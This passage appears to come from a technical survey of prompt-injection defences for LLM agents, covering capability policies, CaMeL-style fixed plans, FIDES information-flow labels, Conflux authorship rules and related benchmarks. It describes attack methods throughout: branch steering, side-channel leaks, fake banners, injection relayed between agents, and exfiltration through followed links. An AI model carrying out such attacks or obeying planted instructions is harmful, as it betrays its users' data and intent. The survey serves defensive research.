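Narisetty and colleagues point out that a reference monitor is harder to verify when a model writes its policy. Reviewers can examine the code that enforces the policy, but they can't examine every policy the model might write. Progent's protection still held in the group's small test with an adaptive attack.

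Progent also lets an organisation set fixed rules for every task. A call that these rules explicitly prohibit stays blocked, but the task's own policy governs any call they do not mention. The algorithm therefore does not guarantee Shi and colleagues' claim that a task's policy can never allow more than the fixed rules do. An organisation should write its limits as prohibitions instead of relying on a list of permitted actions.

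Progent can keep a separate policy for each sub-agent, but its test with several agents used one shared policy because they all worked for the same user. In the CapScope experiment, sharing one policy allowed 33 attacks in 75 runs. Serving the same user is therefore a poor reason to give every agent the same permissions, especially if only some of them read untrusted content.

### Permissions that are too broad or too narrow

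Let *N* be the set of tool calls a task needs and *A* the set its policy allows. Ideally, *A* = *N*, because unneeded calls in *A* give an attacker something to exploit without helping the user, while needed calls missing from *A* leave the agent unable to do part of the task. But before the agent reads anything, the harness can only estimate *N*.

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test tasks whose necessary steps become clear only as the agent works. For example, a shopping agent might find that it must log in to a website before it can pay, or that it must fetch a one-time code from the user's email. The benchmark has 60 such tasks. The results below are for GPT-4o.

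| Defence | How it sets permissions | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No added limits | 53% | 38% |
| Tool Filter | Selects tools at the start | 8% | 4% |
| Progent | Writes a policy and revises it | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Sets limits from a first plan, then checks departures from it | 30% | 1% |

Tool Filter removed tools that seemed unnecessary for the request but that the agent needed later. Progent could add permissions, but its model often chose the wrong permissions when there were many tools. These errors accumulated over long tasks until Progent had blocked nearly every useful tool. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Progent completed 25% of tasks, compared with 52% for the undefended agent. The size of this drop depends partly on the model.

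The results show that a policy can have a low attack rate and still prevent the agent from doing its work. They do not show that Progent would fail on most ordinary requests, because the researchers designed these tasks to expose this weakness and told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. A deployed agent could sometimes ask for a missing permission.

*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the same 60 tasks by how much the request leaves open. It classes 18 as fully specified, 30 as leaving some parameters open and 12 as leaving the action itself open. A request to pay a bill, for instance, identifies the operation but may not name the recipient. A policy written at the start must then either allow payment to anyone or block a payment the user wants.

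A designer can set these limits according to the damage a mistake would cause. In their AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task and used the model-written policy to control the rest. This means the agent less often lacks a permission it needs, while payments, deletions and outgoing messages stay under tighter control.

### Misuse within the limits

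An attacker can still use an injection to exploit a permission that the task needs. If the patcher may edit a source file, malicious text can lead it to add harmful code to that file. An attacker might also persuade a shopping agent to choose one legitimate product over another. Progent does not address this kind of manipulation, or attacks that change only the text the agent gives its user.

CapScope does not keep information confidential either. Its read limits cover the file-reading tool, but the agent can also read files outside those limits with search and navigation commands. Even if the harness restricted those commands, an agent with permission to read one file and write another could copy private information from the first to the second.

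Allowed commands can also have effects that the permission check does not cover. When the runner starts pytest, pytest runs code from the project. In the signing-key example, an attacker who could alter the test fixture could have made it change the key without persuading any agent. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend running allowed commands in a sandbox. The runner's sandbox should make the source folder read-only, so that the tests cannot make changes that the runner has no permission to make.

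## Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

Even when permissions are fixed in advance, a planner that has read an attacker's text can choose among the permitted tool calls. A stricter design sets the sequence of actions from the user's request alone and never shows the planner what the tools return, so an injection in the tool output cannot add a step. The drawback is that the agent cannot choose new steps in response to what it finds.

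### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary software controller runs the tool calls and passes material between the two models.

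Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1, and then to get a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the answer as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model, which has received neither the text of the email nor the summary, then instructs the controller to display VAR2.

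If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, the order may affect what the quarantined model writes, but the model can't delete anything because it can only return text. That text can still do harm if the user believes it. Willison's example is a summary that persuades the user to copy private data into a stranger's web page.

The one exception to this pattern is that the privileged model may read the quarantined model's answer if the controller can check it against a short fixed list, such as a set of categories. An attacker might make the quarantined model return the wrong category, but cannot fit an instruction into the answer.

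Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if a single mistake leaks untrusted text to the privileged model.

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, identified another gap. Willison (2025) explains it with the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. If an attacker has edited the notes, the document may go to the attacker even though the assistant follows the steps the user wanted.

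### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built, keeps the two models and adds a check on the data that passes between steps. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model, which acts as the planner, reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it in a stated format, such as an email address.
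3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers, and records which values it came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call.

CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities. They describe data, whereas the capabilities in Hardy's solution grant a program the right to perform an operation.

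For Bob's document, the planner might write a program like this simplified one:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("most recent")
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the notes name a budget draft that Bob may read, and the email policy allows attachments to be sent only to people who may read them. If no one has tampered with the notes, the interpreter finds Bob's address, fetches the draft, confirms that Bob may read it, and sends it to him. The table shows what happens if an attacker edits the notes first.

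| Edit to the notes | Effect on the program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces Bob's address with an outsider's | *address* changes | The policy refuses, because the outsider may not read the draft |
| Names a salary file that Bob may not read | *name* and *document* change | The policy refuses |
| Names an old draft that Bob may read | *name* and *document* change | Bob receives the wrong document |
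| Adds an order to delete files | None, or a nonsensical value | Nothing is deleted, because the program has no such step |

The attacker can change what a variable contains, but cannot add, remove or reorder the plan's steps. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can alter only the value that model returns.

The policy matters as much as the program. Without it, the first edit would succeed, as it would against the Dual LLM pattern. The third edit works even with the policy, because a rule about who may read a document protects confidentiality but doesn't check whether the document is the one Bob wanted. A designer could require the document's name to come from the user, but this user relied on the notes for the name, so that rule would also block the legitimate request.

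Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this among its main limitations, in a passage Willison quotes. A system can ask the user to approve any call that a policy refuses, but people who see too many such requests start approving them without thinking.

CaMeL's guarantee covers only text that the planner does not read, so pasted text and malicious tool descriptions can still change the program.

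### Checking the plan before it runs

The whole plan exists before the first tool call, so other software can examine it. CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check for such rules. Their system translates the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every move between them. A model checker then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path disconnects it without approval, the checker returns that path, and the planner revises the program. This all happens before any tool runs, so the feedback contains nothing an attacker placed in a tool's output.

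The checker assumes that a loop might stop after any number of repetitions. This keeps the map finite but makes the checker reject some safe programs.

### Choosing a branch and leaking a secret

Many useful programs contain conditions. For example, a program might pay an invoice today if it is overdue and otherwise file it for review. An attacker cannot add a payment to a program that lacks one, but they can trigger this payment by making the invoice look overdue. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

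*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow integrity. An agent has control-flow integrity if every action it takes belongs to the plan made from the user's request. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted data cannot decide which branch runs or set the security-critical details of an action. A branch steering attack can violate data-flow integrity while leaving control-flow integrity intact. CaMeL's fixed program is meant to provide control-flow integrity. CaMeL's policies also protect some of the data flow, but only against dangers the policy writers anticipated.

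Information can also leak through side channels, which are signals such as timing or errors that reveal a secret without any step sending it. CaMeL's designers demonstrated side channels in their own system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains one in which a program fetches a web page once for every item in a private list. Whoever runs the site can count the visits and learn the length of the list. Each fetch is harmless on its own, so a policy that examines them one at a time will allow them all. The interpreter could cap the number of repetitions, combine the fetches into one request, or block calls that change anything while such a loop runs.

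The labels can also be wrong, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows with an example about a bank balance. In a simplified version, a program sets a marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the balance is above a threshold. If the marker is still "yes", the program adds a word to an email. When the balance is high, the interpreter labels the marker as private, but the program skips the step that would have passed this label to the email. The recipient can tell from the missing word that the balance is high, even though the email is not labelled as private.

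One such run leaks a single yes-or-no fact, and most systems of this kind tolerate that leak. The attacker also does not write the program, so they need a user whose request happens to produce a suitable one. These leaks are therefore harder to exploit than an ordinary injection, though an attacker who can predict common plans could look for requests that produce them.

### What a fixed plan costs

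According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported in 2025 that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Narisetty and colleagues caution that these attacks were fixed, and that CaMeL has not undergone the independent adaptive testing that broke the model-level defences. An adaptive attacker would probably look for a useful value to change, a branch to steer or a missing policy, since rewording an injection would gain little against a planner that never reads it.

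AgentDojo suits fixed plans because few of its tasks require the agent to replan. Every task in AgentDyn does, and Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in their main comparison, while undefended agents completed 10% to 60%. For instance, a program written without a login step cannot add one when a website requires it. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks.

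An exact zero for every model may partly reflect how the researchers configured CaMeL. They used its official code, but *AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests on the grounds that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. The result is strong evidence against using CaMeL unchanged for open-ended work, but weaker evidence that no fixed program could do any of these tasks.

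*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and set no policies, so its results isolate the effect of the fixed plan. It used AssetOpsBench, in which a main agent delegates questions about industrial equipment to four specialist agents. Across five models and 112 tasks, running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better planners seem to anticipate more of what a task will need, but two models are little evidence of how far the loss will shrink.

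Most of the failures happened because the main agent committed to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a specialist could not find readings for the requested dates and returned readings for other dates. The main agent's program was already written, so it used those readings as if they were the right ones. An ordinary planner would have read the reply and might have noticed the wrong dates.

Fixed plans also need better tool documentation. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full description of the output format to every tool. A developer writes this description once for each tool, but an agent that connects to new tool servers every week would need new descriptions each time.

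### Plans with many branches

A planner can recover some flexibility by preparing for more situations. Foerster and colleagues did this for computer-use agents, which normally look at the screen before every click. Their planner never sees the screen. Its program uses a quarantined vision model to describe the screen, checks for a predicted condition such as a visible cookie banner, and follows the matching branch.

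The resulting programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that did not run.

Foerster and colleagues report that their system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. This figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, and counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. The system completed 31 of the 109 tasks (28%) on the first attempt. A user would need a way to recognise the successful attempt, and could not safely repeat a task that sends a message or spends money.

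More branches also give an attacker more ways to steer the program. The researchers placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the program's routine step for closing such banners clicked it and opened the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack. A second model, asked to confirm each click, could not reliably tell fake banners from real ones.

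CaMeL's policies are difficult to apply to clicks because the same click can dismiss a banner or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the pointer.

### When one agent instructs another

Securing each agent separately with CaMeL does not secure the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a main agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

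Neither the database agent's planner nor the main agent's planner read the planted text. But the main agent's program inserted the summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent, which treats whatever the main agent sends as its user's request. The notification agent's planner therefore read the injection as a trusted instruction and added an email to the outsider.

The researchers separate instructions from data, much as a parameterised query does. The main agent sends its instruction in one field and any data from tools in a second field that the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keeps its labels when it moves to the next agent.

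They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the two fields. On AssetOpsBench, the extra separation lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

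The averages hide a large difference between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. A fixed plan may still be worth using with the newest models, because the benchmark's attacks are not adaptive and CaMeL's protection against added steps does not depend on how well a model resists attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as general resistance.

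*Kaer* (2026) describes a compromise for groups of agents, in which the planner can repair a plan during the task. An agent that meets a problem can influence the planner's response only by reporting a condition. The main agent accepts the repaired plan only if it satisfies the policies for the task and for each agent, or if the user authorises an exception. A malicious agent could still report a false condition and trigger an unnecessary repair, but it could not dictate the new steps.

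### Six patterns and what they give up

A designer can often avoid the full overhead of CaMeL by building an agent for a narrower job. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to do this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The researchers think a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

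| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Requests the developer did not foresee, and any reasoning about results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading data | New steps based on what it reads | Change the content of a planned call |
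| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Free-form answers, and comparisons between documents while reading them | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Planning based on what the text means | Change a value |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Steps the program does not include | Change a value or steer a branch |
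| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that the answer might need | Act through the data that remains |

Context minimisation addresses direct injection, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query and removes the customer's words from its context before writing its reply.

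A short list of planned tools can still be dangerous. In one case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant organises files using only a search command and a move command. A file containing injected instructions could make the assistant search for sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. They prefer to have a separate model read each file and return one of a few fixed categories, so that a malicious file can affect only its own destination.

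They expect fixed plans to work well for most email and calendar requests, because the steps rarely need to depend on what a message contains. In one of their examples, however, the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan can fix the steps as a search followed by a reply, but the sender's text has to determine what the assistant searches for, so a malicious sender could ask for something confidential. A policy on who may read the information would help here.

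### Adoption by 2026

An article by the security company Sophos in SC Media reports that no mainstream agent harness has adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. It names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. The article is undated but cites research from April 2026, so it describes mid-2026 at the earliest. Later releases or private systems could still use either design. CaMeL's code is public, and both Foerster's and Peters-Gill's teams built on it, but these are research prototypes.

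The work involved is probably part of the explanation. Narisetty and colleagues note that a developer has to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL, whereas Progent can run as a proxy in front of an existing one.

Whether a fixed plan is practical also depends on the kind of agent. Most of the products SC Media names are coding agents, which run a test, read the failure and then decide which file to open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only one of the six patterns, Dual LLM, to software engineering. A coding agent with a fixed plan would have to write its repair, or a branch for every possible repair, before seeing the error. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept that untrusted text will influence such decisions and restrict what the agent may do afterwards.

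## Reducing permissions when untrusted content influences an action

When an agent cannot follow a fixed plan, its designer can let untrusted text influence the choice of action but reduce the agent's permissions once it has read that text. For example, an agent that has read a stranger's bug report might keep permission to edit code in a sandbox but lose permission to publish a release.

### Biba's integrity rule

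The idea comes from a model of data integrity that Biba published at MITRE in 1977, which ranks programs and data by level of trust. Under the two rules that Narisetty and colleagues describe, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level, and no program may write to anything above its own level.

Suppose publishing a release requires a high level and web pages have a low one. Once the agent reads a web page, it drops to the low level, and the harness then refuses to let it publish, whatever the page contained. Both rules are necessary, because the agent could still publish if it kept its high level after reading the page or if the harness recorded the drop without enforcing it. The agent can return to the high level only through endorsement, in which a trusted source vouches for the data.

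The harness never has to detect an injection, but the agent loses the same permissions after reading a harmless page as after reading a malicious one. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note the same conflict between security and usefulness in LOMAC, which brought Biba's rule to ordinary operating systems in 2000.

### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents. Its system, FIDES, attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Code wrapped around each tool sets the labels. For an email, it might mark the body as untrusted and list the sender and recipients as its readers.

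When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter combination of their labels. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

A language model mixes everything in its context, so FIDES gives each output the combined label of the whole context. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

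- A tool with serious consequences runs only if the decision to call it, and its arguments, are trusted.
- A tool that sends data out runs only if every recipient may read that data.

The second policy limits who can learn anything from an email, but an injection can still make the agent send one. A designer can also relax the first policy for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

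Under the first policy, a simple agent loses its most useful tools when it reads its first email. FIDES delays this by keeping untrusted values in variables, as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner may open a variable when its next step depends on the contents. This makes the context untrusted, and the harness blocks consequential calls from then on.

The planner can sometimes avoid opening the variable by asking a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the policy may allow an answer that small to influence a consequential call. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could cause an unwanted meeting but not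 a payment.

This exception needs a limit on the number of questions. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, but combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, even though two answers together distinguish four cases. A plan that branched on twenty yes-or-no answers could let an attacker choose among about a million paths. Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their experiments, so their results do not show how much this matters.

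### What FIDES blocked and what it cost

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either agent. These counts leave out cases that the team judged harmless or wrongly scored.

The zero depends partly on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels already matched the attacks. A designer protecting a real agent doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner saw amounts and dates, which were labelled trusted, judged a large transaction suspicious, and changed the password without opening the untrusted descriptions. This complied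 with the policy, but anyone who can send the user money chooses the amount, so a real bank's agent should probably treat amounts as untrusted too.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
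| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Banking and Slack had the most tasks in which the right next step depended on what the agent read, about 43% of each set. Many banking failures were intended, because the task was to read a file and carry out its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. In travel, the policy allowed most of the necessary tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so FIDES's variables only made the work harder. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so some of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables.

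### Permission from everyone who influenced an action

In these tests, FIDES sorted all data into two classes, so a colleague's report would be trusted for every action or for none. Most organisations, though, trust a colleague with some things and not others. The kernel of Conflux, the system that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose, records who wrote each piece of content and looks up the permissions that person already has. It allows an action only if everyone whose content influenced the action has permission to perform it.

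Let *I*(*e*, *a*) be the set of principals whose content influenced action *a* during run *e*, and let *Pₜ*(*u*, *a*) mean that principal *u* may perform *a* at time *t*. The action escalates privilege if

there is some *u* ∈ *I*(*e*, *a*) for whom *Pₜ*(*u*, *a*) is false.

The kernel cannot observe influence directly, so it uses a recorded set, *D*(*e*, *a*), which contains the authors of everything the agent has read and of the action's important arguments. It allows the action only if this set is known, is not empty, and

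*Pₜ*(*u*, *a*) is true for every *u* ∈ *D*(*e*, *a*).

The agent's permissions are therefore the intersection of those people's permissions. When the agent reads something by another author, it can lose permissions but never gain any. No rule based on text alone could tell the director's note from the contractor's identical one. The two notes now lead to different decisions because the kernel looks up who wrote each one.

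In the paper's main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the repair status given in a report by Ben. Suppose their permissions are:

- Ava: update the record, issue a refund, open a support ticket
- Ben: update the record, restart the server, open a support ticket

Suppose also that the agent then reads an anonymous web page, and that the company lets the public open support tickets but do nothing else.

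| What the agent has read | Whose permissions count | Actions still available |
|---|---|---|
| Ava's request | Ava | Update the record, issue a refund, open a ticket |
| Ben's report as well | Ava and Ben | Update the record, open a ticket |
| The web page, recorded as written by the public | Ava, Ben and the public | Open a ticket |
| The web page, with no recorded author | Unknown | None |

After reading Ben's report, the agent can no longer issue the refund, because Ben may not issue one. The agent can never restart the server, because Ava may not do that. When the agent then reads the web page, it also loses permission to make the update that Ava wanted, even if the page is harmless.

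The agent could avoid this by updating the record before it opens the page, or by having a separate sub-agent read the page. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. It works only if the update does not depend on the page. If Ava wants the record to include something the page says, changing the order of the steps will not help, and someone with permission has to vouch for that information.

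Ben can still write a false status in his report, and the agent will copy it into the record. This gives him no new power, since he could have made the same false entry himself. But the rule governs kinds of action, not their arguments, so permission to issue refunds would not limit the amount or the recipient. Conflux checks arguments separately. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary messages, for which Conflux separately checks who may see the information and who has consented to sharing it.

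### A complete record of influence

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action under the kernel's control escalates privilege if five conditions hold:

1. Every such action goes through the kernel and runs only if the kernel and the separate checks allow it.
2. The record includes everyone who influenced the action.
3. The software applies the rule as written.
4. The harness carries out exactly the action that the kernel checked, under the permissions in force at that moment.
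5. The kernel knows who is in the recorded set, and the set contains at least one principal.

Reading can only add people to the record, so by the second condition the record includes everyone who influenced the action when the kernel decides. The kernel allows the action only if all of them have permission, so nobody who influenced an action it allows can lack permission for it.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as the author, the record no longer shows that the attacker wrote any of it. The system therefore has to keep each source's authors on record when text is copied, and anything the agent writes has to be recorded as also coming from everyone whose text it had read. The same rule has to cover the agent's saved notes. Otherwise, the agent could regain its permissions by writing down a web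 page's advice and reading it in a new session.

People can also influence an agent without writing anything. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a message gateway and uses it to deliver a genuine message from one trusted person while withholding another person's message that contradicts it. The record names the author of the delivered message but not the attacker, who chose what the agent would see. Their condition requires the system to record any relay that controls which messages reach the model. By that standard, the record should also include a search engine, since it determines which pages the agent finds. The company would then have to decide what a search engine may do.

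The evidence that Conflux works in practice is thin. The researchers explored small abstract models of the system and found no violation in the ones they could search completely. Another set of checks used a model with one person, one action and one permission. Their runs on AgentDojo involved only reading, so they did not test whether the kernel blocks harmful actions or how much useful work it prevents. The paper does not claim that agents will finish their tasks or that the rule keeps information confidential.

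### Permissions that shrink until the agent is useless

An agent that reads widely will soon have a long list of people who have influenced it, and one person without permission is enough to block an action. The length of the list depends on how precisely the system records authorship. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of recording it on 351 constructed cases. In 208 of them, the agent could complete the task without escalating anyone's privilege, and in 48 a careless rule would permit an escalation.

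| Whose permissions the rule checks | Average number of people | Safe tasks allowed | Escalations permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who could have written the content | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did contribute to it | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Checking everyone with edit access to a document blocked 35 safe tasks, about one in six, while checking only the people who had edited it blocked none. A company whose shared documents keep an authenticated history of each change could therefore use this rule and block fewer safe tasks than a company that only knows who had access. The comparison didn't involve a language model, so it doesn't show how an agent would respond to a refusal.

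Even with a perfect history, an agent that reads fifty documents and uses one would still give its answer the labels of all fifty. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds which messages influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only those messages' labels, and it was about as useful as the original.

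### Missing labels

Some content will have no label, because a developer forgot to add one or an old system never recorded the author. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. If a developer connects a new tool and forgets to label its output, the system would trust strangers' text as much as the user's request. The agent would work normally, so the mistake might go unnoticed.

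In Conflux, by contrast, the kernel refuses every action it controls if the author of any input is unknown. This is safer and makes the mistake obvious, but an agent connected to an old archive might be unable to do anything. An operator under pressure could then label the whole archive as trusted, which would recreate the first problem. A better temporary label is a named principal with very few permissions, like the public in Ava's example, which lets the agent do some harmless work while someone identifies the authors.

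### Two rules that need no tracking

A designer who cannot track who wrote the content an agent reads can check the agent's tools instead. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent read the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, and the designer can check for the combination before the agent runs.

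Willison thinks an agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of a data-theft attack to remove. He praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026 and limits the network requests ChatGPT can make. An injection can still affect what ChatGPT writes in this mode, but has fewer ways to send private data to an attacker.

Routes for sending data out are easy to miss, though. Claude's web tool refused addresses that the model had composed itself, which blocked the obvious way to put private data in a web request. But it followed links on pages it had already fetched, so a hostile site could learn private details from the links the agent chose. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following those links. Salesforce's list of approved image sources included an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive customer data. Salesforce corrected the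 list and added stricter controls on outgoing links.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. For a mail assistant, the designer could remove A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, remove B by running the assistant without the user's real data, or restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The first option can fail because a trusted friend may forward a stranger's email.

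Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, the agent might browse the internet without access to internal systems, then later gain that access but permanently lose the ability to communicate. This is a crude form of Biba's rule that uses one switch instead of labels on every piece of data.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's Rule of Two had marked the combination of untrusted input (A) and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C) as safe. If an agent reads strangers' comments and can delete forum posts, an injection could make it delete the forum even if it holds no private data. In its post, Meta describes the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege and doesn't claim that following it is sufficient.

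Both rules also ignore differences in what people inside an organisation may authorise. If the agent counts Ben's report as trustworthy, the Rule of Two lets it issue a refund that Ben had no right to issue. If it counts the report as untrustworthy, even the routine update needs supervision. Conflux would allow the update and refuse the refund, provided the record of authorship was complete. Some uses of the Rule of Two also need such records, such as Meta's example of an internal coding agent, which filters out untrustworthy data by checking who wrote it.

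Anthropic has suggested that a good enough monitor might make it unnecessary to remove any of an agent's permissions. In August 2026, Willison discussed an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models running Claude Code's auto mode. The attacks covered 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that a monitor could catch a malicious package that presented its harmful step as ordinary preparation for running tests. If the agent had no valuable credentials and no open network connection, little would be at risk even if the monitor missed the package.

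### Who may restore trust in data

An agent sometimes has to act on untrusted content because the user asked it to. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email listing ten jobs. If the planner opens the email, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each job separately. The paper's system, PRUDENTIA, built on FIDES, can instead ask the user to endorse the email. The harness then labels the email as trusted, and the agent can do all ten jobs after that one decision.

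PRUDENTIA also tells the planner about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. On AgentDojo with the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA would have needed 19.2 approvals or endorsements across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. The two systems completed about the same share of tasks, 73.2% and 75.7%. The researchers counted the requests and assumed a person would accept them, so the experiment does not show whether people endorse the right things.

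The planner may ask for an endorsement but must not give one, for the same reason that it must not approve its own access requests. Whoever endorses the data must also have permission for the action that follows. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's model, an endorsement can change a piece of content's recorded authors but cannot give anyone new permissions. If Ava vouched for Ben's report and the system recorded it as hers, the agent could again issue a refund, because Ava may do so, but it still could not restart the server.

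Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users lift confidentiality labels in the same way. Whether someone may share private information usually depends on the recipient and the purpose, so PRUDENTIA asks the user about each disclosure separately.

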